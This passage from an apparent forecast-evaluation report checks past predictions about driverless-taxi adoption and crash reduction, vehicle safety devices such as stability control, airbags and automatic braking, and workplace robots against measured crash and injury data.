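Arbib and Seba were much closer on how fast driverless taxis would spread than on when the spread would start. They forecast that driverless taxis' share of passenger miles would rise from 1% after one year to 95% after ten. On a logistic curve, that requires the share to multiply by about 2.3 a year at first. Waymo's fleet has recently been doubling every year. If driverless taxis' share followed a logistic curve with that early growth rate, it would reach 50% in about 2040 and 95% in about 2045. This is an illustration, not a forecast. It rests on one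 year of growth at one company, and fast growth from a small base usually slows once companies have expanded into the easier cities.

In 2019, the fuel consultant Tammy Klein wrote in Transport Energy Strategies' *Rethinking RethinkX Two Years Later* that RethinkX's forecasts were unlikely to come true. Every expert she had asked, including people at several car companies, expected the real introduction of driverless cars in the United States in 2025 at the earliest. Those experts were closer than RethinkX, although Waymo opened its first public service only a year later. Klein also quoted the transport researcher Ashley Nunes, who had calculated that a driverless taxi would cost users significantly more per mile than owning a car. Nunes argued that taxi drivers spend about half their time looking for fares, and that removing the driver would not eliminate that wasted time. Waymo's empty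 miles suggest that he was right on that point.

In RethinkX's own assessment, *From Prediction to Reality*, Libby wrote in 2025 that the original report's view of the future was only now starting to unfold. He has a fair case on some points. In 2017, when no driverless taxi service existed, Arbib and Seba expected such services to start in large cities, run as fleets and use electric cars, and all three have happened. Many rival forecasters expected families to own driverless cars, which has proved less accurate.

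But Libby summarises the switch as taking "just a decade or so" and leaves out the numbers that made the report famous, including the 95%, the 2021 starting date and the forecast that petrol-car sales and dealers would end by 2024. He does note that US car sales had fallen from about 18 million a year to about 16 million. Arbib and Seba had forecast 5.6 million for 2030.

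## Forecasts of how many crashes driverless cars would prevent

Besides promising launch dates, developers of driverless cars promised that the cars would prevent most crashes. General Motors, for example, called them a key part of reaching "zero crashes", as Bellon reported in *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020). Such promises are forecasts of effect per unit. Developers usually made them by taking the share of crashes that investigators attribute to drivers and assuming that a machine driver would prevent all of those crashes.

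### Where the 94% comes from

Forecasters usually took the share of crashes due to drivers to be 94%, a figure from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its investigators went to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007 and normally gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) summarises the results for 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.19 million nationwide. Investigators assigned 94% of the critical reasons to drivers, 2% to vehicles and 2% to surroundings such as slick roads, and could not determine the other 2%.

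NHTSA describes the critical reason as "often the last failure in the causal chain" before a crash. If a bush hides the warning sign for a sharp, icy bend and a driver takes the bend slightly too fast, the last failure is the driver's speed. The crash is therefore counted in the 94% assigned to drivers, although a visible sign or a gritted road might also have prevented it. NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

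The survey was also narrower than "94% of crashes" suggests. According to Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, it covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. That leaves out minor crashes and those in the early hours, when drunk and sleepy drivers are common. Investigators also checked vehicles only from the outside, so they probably missed some mechanical faults.

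Even a perfect survey could not support the forecast by itself, because in the formula from the first section, 94% is at best the share of the problem that the machine can address. Forecasters who turned it into "94% fewer crashes" also assumed that the effect per unit was 100%, meaning that a driverless car would never make a driver's mistakes and would add none of its own.

### McKinsey's 90%

In *Ten ways autonomous driving could redefine the automotive world*, published by the consultancy McKinsey, Bertoncello and Wee (2015) drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and wrote that self-driving cars and driver assistance could reduce US crashes by up to 90%. Crashes cost the US economy $212 billion in 2012, so a 90% cut would have saved about $190 billion that year.

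People who quote these numbers often drop the conditions. The 90% includes the effect of driver assistance. McKinsey's timeline places it in an era when self-driving cars are the main means of transport, and its text gives the date as "by midcentury". The $190 billion is 90% of the 2012 cost, which assumes costs fall in proportion to the number of crashes.

The article gives no calculation for the 90% figure. Because the forecast is "up to" 90%, only a larger reduction could prove it wrong. The forecast is for 2050, so it can't be judged yet, but researchers can already test whether driverless cars crash far less per mile.

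### A third, or 72%

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, was more sceptical. Its *Robot cars won't retire crash-test dummies anytime soon* (2016) described one scenario in which privately owned self-driving cars would at first drive themselves mainly on interstates. Interstates accounted for about 33% of miles driven in the US in 2014 but only 17% of road deaths and 9% of injuries, so even if every interstate mile were driverless and free of crashes, deaths would fall by at most 17%. The arithmetic is sound, but the first real driverless service expanded on city streets and reached freeways last.

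Four years later, IIHS went back to the crash files behind the 94%. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted the driver errors in more than 5,000 crashes into five groups:

- Sensing and perceiving: the driver was distracted, could not see or noticed a hazard too late.
- Predicting: the driver misjudged a gap, or what someone else would do.
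- Planning and deciding: the driver went too fast, followed too closely or broke a traffic law.
- Execution and performance: the driver steered or braked badly, for example when trying to avoid a collision.
- Incapacitation: the driver was drunk, drugged, ill or asleep.

In this forecast, every vehicle drives itself, sees better than a person and can't be drunk or tired. These cars would prevent the 23% of crashes that involved only perception errors and the 10% that involved incapacitation, 33% in all. The other 67% could still happen if designers let the cars make the same choices as people. Planning and deciding errors played a part in 41% of crashes, execution errors in 23% and prediction errors in 17%. These add up to more than 67% because many crashes involved more than one error.

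IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) says in its opening lines that driverless cars might prevent only a third of crashes "if automated systems drive too much like people". To prevent more, designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. News reports often gave the figure without the condition. For example, The Next Web's *Autonomous cars won’t prevent as many accidents as we’ve been told* (2020) reported that a switch to driverless cars would avoid only a third of accidents.

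Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, objected the same day that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. IIHS had linked speeding to 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres to 15%. PAVE (2020) added both shares to the 34% of crashes it took IIHS to consider preventable, and got 72%.

| Method | Crashes it assumes the car prevents | Share |
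|---|---|---|
| Usual method | All those with a driver's error as the last failure | 94% |
| IIHS | Perception errors alone, and incapacitation | 33% |
| PAVE | The same, plus speeding and illegal manoeuvres | 72% |

All three numbers come from the same survey, and the second and third differ only because of one assumption about how designers would program the cars. PAVE's assumption was more realistic, but its sum counts a crash twice if it involved both speeding and an illegal turn. A car that keeps to the limit may also still have the crash if the driver's other mistake was enough to cause it. PAVE also described the IIHS figure as a share of road deaths, when it was a share of crashes.

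Brad Templeton, who made the London forecast, argues in *IIHS is wrong* that the study ranked the errors wrongly. He says planning and execution are the easiest parts for a computer, because developers can rehearse dangerous situations millions of times in simulation, and that predicting what people will do is the hard part. He also says many human crashes need two lapses at once, such as following too closely while looking at the radio. He expects developers to fix each lapse before it can coincide with another, and thinks computers will make one very bad mistake where people make three small ones. He argues that no survey of human error can give the true percentage, because developers decide how safe a car must be before they release it.

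This last objection is the strongest, and it applies equally to the 94% and 72% figures. A list of human mistakes shows what a machine could improve on, but not how well the machine will perform.

### The record per mile

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for their effect on crashes to be measured directly. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows how many vehicles were in crashes per million miles, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers, regardless of who was at fault.

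| Crash severity | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Crash rates differ within a city, so it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 (3.77 × 0.68), and the reduction would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

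Comparisons also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 5.93 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Dividing a driverless fleet's crashes by its miles effectively gives a rate of crashed vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

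Waymo has an interest in the answer, so the IIHS study of July 2026 is important evidence. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the crash reports that NHTSA requires from driverless-car companies. These include trivial contacts that a human driver would never report, such as a scraped underside in a car park entrance. They read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three had to agree; otherwise all three settled the case by discussion.

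The 1,692 records covered 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were real crashes on public roads with the automation on. Of these crashes, 159 were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo with no driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

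The next table compares the two sources by city.

| City | Waymo miles in the IIHS study (millions) | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS | Injury crashes, IIHS | Injury crashes, Waymo to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 35% lower | 75% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 71% lower | 78% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3% higher | None | 84% lower |
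| Atlanta | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | 87% lower |

The Austin result in the IIHS study means very little because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo had two reportable crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. In San Francisco, Waymo worked mostly in the dense city itself, but IIHS compared it with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Dense streets have more crashes, so the comparison probably makes Waymo look worse than it was. Waymo's own human benchmark for the Bay Area is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of that gap.

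The choice of benchmark can therefore change a city's result a lot. But IIHS found almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes without correcting for unreported crashes and with a stricter test of which Waymo crashes to count. In an earlier study, IIHS found that Google's test cars had a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers, so the advantage has also lasted as the service grew.

### What the comparison leaves out

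Waymo's cars drive an easier set of roads than people do. They operate in areas the company has chosen and mapped, and the record through June 2026 contains almost no snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Neither source adjusts for time of day.

About half the Waymos that crashed in the IIHS study were empty, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better. This can't explain the whole result, because airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an open airbag also fell by 82%.

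Waymo's cars in California drive almost one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, so a rider who leaves a private car at home replaces one mile of driving with almost two. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the human rate per mile driven, which becomes about 36% per mile the passenger travels. The reduction in injury crashes is then about 64% instead of 82%. The difference is smaller for someone who would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, because taxis also drive around empty.

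The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. That average is the right comparison for forecasting how many crashes the country would avoid, but a careful driver in a new car is harder to beat. A study of 25 million Waymo miles, which Waymo cites, found that its cars had 90% fewer injury insurance claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

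A more serious limit is that all of this concerns one company, Waymo. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work there, point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that Waymo is the only developer that publishes enough data for such a comparison. In 2023, the year Cruise stopped, its driverless cars had 38 crashes serious enough for the IIHS count, while Waymo's had 16 over 9 million miles. Cruise published no usable mileage, so nobody can calculate its crash rate. If companies with poor records publish less and close sooner, the published evidence will make driverless cars as a group look safer than they are.

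### Deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare to settle the question yet. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none (e^−1.1 ≈ 0.33).

Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were half that, it would have about three, but an average human fleet would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time. For this reason, Waymo does not yet report deaths separately and includes them with serious injuries. The 95% reduction in that category makes a lower death rate likely, but almost all the evidence comes from injuries that people survived.

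Counting crashes regardless of fault also adds deaths that no car could have prevented. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

### Freeways

All these figures exclude freeways, so they leave out the most awkward evidence of 2026. Waymo halted freeway rides in May after its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the problem (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered an active closure on US Route 101, and another incident involved highway patrol cars on Interstate 280, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*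 (2026). The department called the repeated entries an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them.

None of this shows that Waymo is worse than people on freeways, since nobody has published a comparison. But it fits Templeton's expectation that computers would make different mistakes from people. Attentive human drivers rarely follow a closed ramp into a work site, so a survey of human crashes would not reveal the problem. Templeton was less accurate about repairs. He expected developers to fix any lapse quickly, but this one came back after a restriction, a recall and nearly six months. Because the cars share software, developers can send a fix to all of them, but every car has the fault until a fix works.

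### Who was right per mile

PAVE's forecast of 72% was the closest. It falls inside the IIHS confidence interval for all reportable crashes and is somewhat below the result for injury crashes. The match is partly luck, because PAVE's figure was for a country where every car drives itself, while Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers, who sometimes crash into them.

The IIHS forecast that driverless cars would prevent a third of crashes is rated "cannot be scored" because it applied to cars that take the same risks as human drivers, and Waymo designed its cars to keep to speed limits. Waymo's reduction was more than twice as large, but it would be unfair to count the forecast as a miss for that reason. IIHS had also said what designers would need to do to prevent more than a third of crashes, and Waymo did much of it. IIHS can fairly be criticized for choosing a condition that was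 unlikely to hold, since developers were already saying in 2020 that their cars would not speed, and for giving its release a headline that made the condition easy to forget.

Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers between vehicles at intersections, where drivers must judge gaps and predict what others will do. Templeton had called prediction the hardest task, and it may still be, but Waymo has had few such crashes. The smallest reduction is in rear-end collisions, at 48%. IIHS found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven vehicles did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

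That difference allows a rough test of McKinsey's 90%. IIHS judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. If every car on those streets were a Waymo, most crashes that other drivers now cause would disappear. The remaining 10, at about two cars each, would put some 20 cars in crashes over 50 million miles, or 0.4 per million miles, about 90% below the human rate. Ten crashes on mostly slow streets are weak evidence for a whole country, and pedestrians and cyclists would still make mistakes. But McKinsey's upper limit is plausible if nearly every car is driverless.

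### The effect on the country

The total effect also depends on how many miles driverless cars drive. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), or about 208 million a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is about 0.0063%, or one mile in 16,000. No other company's driverless cars come close to that mileage, so Waymo accounts for nearly all driverless miles in the US.

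The simplest estimate multiplies that share by the effect per mile, which gives 0.0063% × 0.82 ≈ 0.005%, or one injury crash in 19,000. This is somewhat low, because Waymo drives on busy streets with many crashes, and when one car avoids a two-car crash, the other car avoids it too.

Waymo's own estimate is higher, at 13 fewer injury crashes a week, or about 680 a year. The country had about 3.2 million injury crashes in 2022, if 37% of the 5.93 million police-reported crashes injured someone, as in the cities IIHS studied, and 32% of all injury crashes went unreported. Waymo's estimate equals about 0.02% of that total. By either estimate, the reduction is far too small to see in national statistics.

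Road deaths rose instead. NHTSA's estimate for the first half of 2016 was 17,775, about 10% more than in the first half of 2015. The full-year total was 36,560 in 2018, according to IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020), and 39,345 in 2024, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Driverless cars drove too few miles to have caused or prevented this rise. At the 2024 rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering Waymo's current yearly distance would be expected to have crashes that kill two or three people.

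To cut injury crashes nationally by 1%, driverless cars would have to drive about 1.2% of all miles, by the simple calculation. That is about 190 times what Waymo drives now, and would take between seven and eight years to reach if its mileage doubled every year. Fleet turnover is also slow. In most of the forecasts that Agrawal and colleagues collected, driverless cars passed half of the fleet only by 2050. If they drove half of all miles with the same 82% effect, injury crashes would fall by at least 41%, and by more once their ability to prevent two-car crashes is included. McKinsey's 90% reduction would require almost everyone to have switched by 2050.

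## Safety forecasts for driver-assistance devices and workplace robots

Driverless cars still cover too few miles to affect national crash totals, however few crashes Waymo's cars have per mile. Driver-assistance devices have been spreading for decades, so researchers can compare forecasts for them with national road deaths.

### How a regulator forecasts lives saved

NHTSA estimates the benefits of a safety device before requiring carmakers to fit it. Aiken and Brumbaugh (2023), in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, describe how. Analysts count the people who died in crashes that the device might have prevented, which they call the target population. They multiply that number by the device's effectiveness, the share of those deaths it would prevent. If some cars already have the device, they adjust the count to show how many people would have died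 without it. Finally, they spread the benefits over the years it takes for new cars to replace old ones. In any one year:

lives saved = deaths in target crashes × effectiveness × share of cars fitted

This is the formula from the first section, applied to deaths.

Analysts can estimate a device's effectiveness from crash records if some cars on the road already have it. Otherwise they rely on simulations, track tests and panels of experts. The forecasts in this section were much more accurate when analysts had real crashes to compare.

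### Stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels when a car starts to spin or to plough straight on in a bend. It mainly prevents single-vehicle crashes in which a driver loses control and leaves the road. NHTSA made it compulsory in 2007, with a phase-in that ended in September 2011. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, NHTSA forecast that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it.

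Carmakers had already fitted electronic stability control (ESC) to about 29% of 2006 models, so NHTSA could estimate its effectiveness from crash records. In *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (2014), NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane repeated the analysis with more data. For car models that had gained ESC, he compared fatal crashes in the last few model years before the change with those in the first few after it. To allow for differences in how many cars were on the road, he used a control group of crashes that ESC could hardly have prevented, such as those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

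The cars without ESC had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 control crashes, a ratio of 0.246. The cars with ESC had 98 fatal rollovers and 986 control crashes, a ratio of 0.099. The second ratio is 40% of the first, so ESC prevented about 60% of fatal rollovers in cars.

The table compares the 2007 forecasts with Kahane's results. The comparison is inexact because NHTSA forecast crashes of every severity, Kahane counted only fatal ones, and his light trucks include pickups and vans as well as SUVs.

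| Reduction due to ESC | Forecast in 2007 | Measured in fatal crashes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle crashes, cars | 34% | 38% (30% to 45%) |
| Single-vehicle crashes, SUVs | 59% | 56% (50% to 61%) |
| Rollovers, cars | 71% | 60% (49% to 68%) |
| Rollovers, SUVs | 84% | 74% (68% to 79%) |

The forecasts for single-vehicle crashes were very good. Those for rollovers were too high, although both count as near misses under the 30% rule. One likely reason for the overestimate is that carmakers first put ESC in luxury cars and expensive SUVs, so the early samples did not represent ordinary vehicles.

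A later study, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), also found a smaller effect on rollovers. Using police-reported crashes of all severities from 2013 to 2015, Webb found that ESC reduced rollovers by 47.7%, with a wide interval of 16% to 67%. Webb left out about half the vehicles because the police had not recorded their speed. The report also gives the reduction as 51.6%, but that is a misreading of an odds ratio of 0.516, which means a reduction of 48.4%.

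Electronic stability control (ESC) has much less effect on crashes overall. A 2011 NHTSA analysis found that cars with ESC were only 5% less likely to be in a police-reported crash of any kind, because most crashes don't involve a loss of control.

### Scaling up to every car

NHTSA estimates the lives saved by ESC from the number of people who died in vehicles that had it. If *D* people would have died without ESC and its effectiveness is *E*, then *F* = *D* × (1 − *E*) people still die, and ESC saves *D* × *E* = *F* × *E* / (1 − *E*) lives. In 2015, 1,411 people died in relevant single-vehicle crashes in cars with ESC as standard equipment, and 861 in light trucks. With Kahane's percentages, ESC saved an estimated 1,411 × 0.378 / 0.622 = 857 lives in cars and 861 × 0.559 / 0.441 = 1,091 in light trucks. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) gives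 a total of 1,949 after rounding, up from 896 in 2011.

By 2014, carmakers had built about 118 million vehicles with ESC since model year 2006, equal to 46.5% of the fleet. Dividing 1,949 by 0.465 gives a rough estimate of 4,200 lives saved a year if every vehicle had ESC, which is below NHTSA's range. This makes the forecast look worse than it was, because the 46.5% includes cars whose buyers chose ESC as an option, while the 1,949 excludes them. The 1,949 also excludes crashes between vehicles, which the forecast included.

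The deaths themselves give a better estimate. Cars with standard ESC accounted for 23.2% of the relevant deaths in 2015, so there were about 9,800 in all. Another 1,351 people died in models where ESC was optional, and about 6,200 in models without it. If every vehicle had had ESC, the yearly saving would have been made up of:

- 1,949 lives in the vehicles that had it as standard.
- 2,300 to 3,400 lives in the vehicles without it. The low figure treats them all as cars, and the high one treats them all as light trucks.
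- 600 to 1,100 lives in the models where it was optional, depending on how many buyers had already chosen it.

That makes 4,900 to 6,500 lives a year in single-vehicle crashes alone. Kahane also found that ESC reduced drivers' at-fault involvement in fatal crashes with other vehicles by 16%. About 12,600 people died in passenger vehicles in other crashes in 2015, so this reduction could save up to about 2,000 more lives. The total is then between 4,900 and 8,500, mostly within NHTSA's range of 5,300 to 9,600.

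This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that ESC would help the drivers of older cars as much as it helped those in Kahane's sample. It also starts from fewer deaths than NHTSA had in mind, because deaths in passenger vehicles fell by about 30% between 2004 and 2015. NHTSA's forecast, one of the best in this report, is strictly "not yet due" because some vehicles still lack ESC, but it is on course to be met.

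NHTSA also correctly forecast ESC adoption in new vehicles, but the agency had the power to require the technology. All new light vehicles have had ESC since model year 2012. Carmakers already planned to fit it to 71% of 2011 models, so NHTSA attributed only 1,547 to 2,534 of the lives saved each year to its rule.

Older vehicles are taking longer to disappear than forecasters expected. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the insurers' data institute linked to IIHS, once estimated that electronic stability control (ESC) would take 34 years to reach 95% of vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet. Carmakers introduced ESC in model year 1995, so the estimate implied a date of about 2029. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) moves the date to 2034. In 2023, 80% of registered vehicles had ESC as standard or optional equipment. New-car sales fell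 sharply in 2020, and owners have been keeping cars longer.

NHTSA's later *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the agency's standards prevented about 40,000 deaths in 2019, including those prevented by seat belts and airbags. This estimate also uses effectiveness measured after the devices were in use, so it is more reliable than a forecast, but it combines many devices and doesn't test the ESC forecast separately.

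### Airbags

Airbags aren't automation, but researchers have checked the forecast for them unusually thoroughly. In 1984 NHTSA required carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically, with airbags or self-fastening belts. *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham, 2002) compared the 1984 assumptions with 1997 data and found three main errors. Analysts had overestimated how well airbags worked and how many people would die or be injured without them, and had underestimated how many people would wear seat belts.

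NHTSA's early estimate of airbag effectiveness was much too high. In 1984 it expected an airbag alone to reduce a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 20% to 40%. By 2001 it had estimated from real crashes that airbags reduced the risk for drivers by about 14% without a seat belt and 11% with one. Few cars had airbags in 1984, so analysts had little crash data to work from.

The error about seat belts came partly from the rule itself. NHTSA had offered to drop the requirement if enough states passed laws making people wear belts. Many states did, and belt use rose from about one in seven people to more than two in three by the late 1990s. Belts save many of the people an airbag would otherwise have saved, so the rise in belt use reduced the number of lives each airbag saved.

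Thompson and colleagues still judged airbags a reasonable investment, though a less attractive one than analysts would have expected from the 1984 inputs. They noted that critics often accuse regulators' methods of being biased against safety rules, whereas in this case the bias favored the rule.

### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes release and reapply the brakes many times a second so that the wheels keep turning during an emergency stop. In track tests, cars with antilock brakes usually stopped in a shorter distance on wet surfaces, and drivers could steer while braking hard. Safety experts therefore expected far fewer crashes, but according to the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), early research did not show the expected benefit.

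NHTSA found that antilock brakes prevent crashes and injuries but not deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, Kahane and Dang (2009) found that antilock brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks. In cars, fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, but fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%, and the overall effect on fatal crashes was close to zero.

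One possible reason is that drivers changed how they drove. In Munich in the 1980s, the psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a taxi fleet in which only some cars had antilock brakes. The two groups had about the same number of accidents. Observers rode along without telling the drivers why, and found that those with antilock brakes drove more aggressively and braked harder. One taxi fleet can't show how most motorists behave, and later data show a modest benefit from the brakes. But a track test can't detect this change in driving, because the test driver has no reason to drive faster.

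Antilock brakes and electronic stability control (ESC) use much of the same hardware, but their forecasts were based on different evidence. Supporters of antilock brakes relied on stopping distances, while NHTSA had several years of crash records for cars with ESC.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't. Early systems only sounded a warning. In 2008 Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated that such warnings could in theory have prevented 69% to 81% of rear-end crashes, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. His estimate covered all the crashes the warnings could address, including any they might not prevent in practice.

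IIHS later measured the effect in police-reported crashes. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than the same models without it, and cars that also braked by themselves did so 50% less often. Automatic braking therefore achieved about two-thirds of its theoretical effect, but the warning achieved little more than a third because the driver still had to react in time. In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and the US government reported that automatic emergency braking prevented 46% of such crashes in 2015 to 2017 models and 52% in 2021 to 2023 models.

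AEB also seems to improve as carmakers update it. Insurance claims on Mazdas fell further as the company bundled and updated its driver-assistance features, according to HLDI findings reported in Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026). But IIHS reported in 2022 that AEB did not work as well at night, so daylight results can hide weaknesses. By 2025 braking for pedestrians at night had improved but still varied a lot between models, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

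The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) estimates that 28% of registered vehicles had automatic emergency braking (AEB) in 2023. If those vehicles drove average distances and AEB halved the rear-end crashes they caused, it prevented about 14% of all rear-end crashes that year (0.28 × 0.50). HLDI expects the share of vehicles with AEB to reach 51% in 2028 and 95% in 2045. On the same assumptions, AEB would prevent about 25% of rear-end crashes in 2028 and 48% in 2045, even if the device did not improve.

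Forecasts of lives saved by automatic emergency braking (AEB) vary widely because they measure different things. According to Automotive Fleet, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports used NHTSA analysis to forecast that AEB, lane-departure warnings and blind-spot warnings would together prevent 11,000 deaths a year if every vehicle had them. NHTSA forecast that its tougher 2024 standard for AEB would save at least 360 lives a year. That figure covers only the extra benefit of the standard, because most new cars already had some form of AEB.

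The forecast of 11,000 can't be checked until the mid-2040s, when almost every vehicle will have the features. It looks ambitious because it is higher than the top of NHTSA's range for ESC, even though two of the three features only warn the driver. Rear-end crashes are common but seldom fatal, so most of the reduction in deaths would have to come from lane-departure warnings. AAA's *Examining Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies In Uncertain Future* (2023) is more cautious and calls for "realistic expectations" about the size and timing of the benefits.

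### Volvo's aim for 2020

In the late 2000s Volvo announced that by 2020 nobody should be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo. The company called this a vision, but the press treated it as a target. Volvo expected to achieve it through better crash protection and driver assistance, including automatic emergency braking.

In March 2019 Volvo conceded that technology alone would not eliminate deaths and serious injuries in its new cars. It named speeding, drunk driving and distraction as the remaining problems, and said it would limit the top speed of its new cars to 180 kilometres an hour.

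Volvo never published a worldwide count of deaths in its new cars, but it very probably missed its target of zero. In 2015 about 88 people died in the United States for every million passenger vehicles (22,441 deaths among 254 million vehicles). Volvo sold about 700,000 cars in 2019. Even if those cars were ten times safer than the average American vehicle, about six people would still be expected to die in them in a year. This report therefore scores the target as missed, although zero is much harsher than the usual percentage target, since a company that cut deaths by 90% would also have missed it.

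Volvo's aim made no allowance for drivers' behavior, and the device it relied on most could not stop someone from driving drunk at high speed.

### Robots in factories

Makers of industrial robots have promised safer workplaces since 1961, when the first one began lifting hot metal parts out of a casting machine at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. The idea is that a person can't be hurt doing a dangerous task if a machine does it. But robots can also hurt people. In 1979, one killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts.

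Hardly anyone put a number and a date on the promised reduction in injuries, so researchers have had no forecast to compare with the measured effect. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American local labour markets where industries had adopted many robots with those where they had adopted few. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots (roughly the gap between an average area and a highly exposed one) reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year.

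The result supports the promise, but robots may have either made jobs safer or removed the most dangerous ones, which would lower the average injury rate even if no remaining job improved. The team also studied German workers over time and found that the same people's jobs became about 4% less physically demanding and that disability fell by about 5%, which suggests that the remaining jobs did get safer.

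Robots may also harm workers in other ways. In American areas more exposed to robots, deaths related to drugs or alcohol increased and mental health got worse. The German data showed no significant effect on mental health. Job losses may explain the difference, since robots affected employment differently in the two countries (see the next section).

### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouses are a good test of the claim that robots make work safer, because the company has run some with robots and some without at the same time. It bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. In warehouses without robots, workers called pickers walk miles each shift to fetch goods from shelves, while in the others robots carry the shelves to pickers, who stand in one place.

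Amazon has said that robots make work at its sites safer. In October 2023 it reported that its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries per hour worked in 2022 than its other sites, and 18% fewer injuries that caused lost time. A recordable injury is one that needs more than first aid, and US employers must log it for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

Journalists had found the opposite for earlier years. *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis* (Evans, 2020), written for the news organisation Reveal, used internal records from 150 Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2019. The rate of serious injuries was about 50% higher in warehouses with robots than in those without. At the warehouse in Tracy, California, the rate almost quadrupled in the years after robots arrived. Amazon disputed Reveal's interpretation and said that it recorded injuries more fully than other companies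 do.

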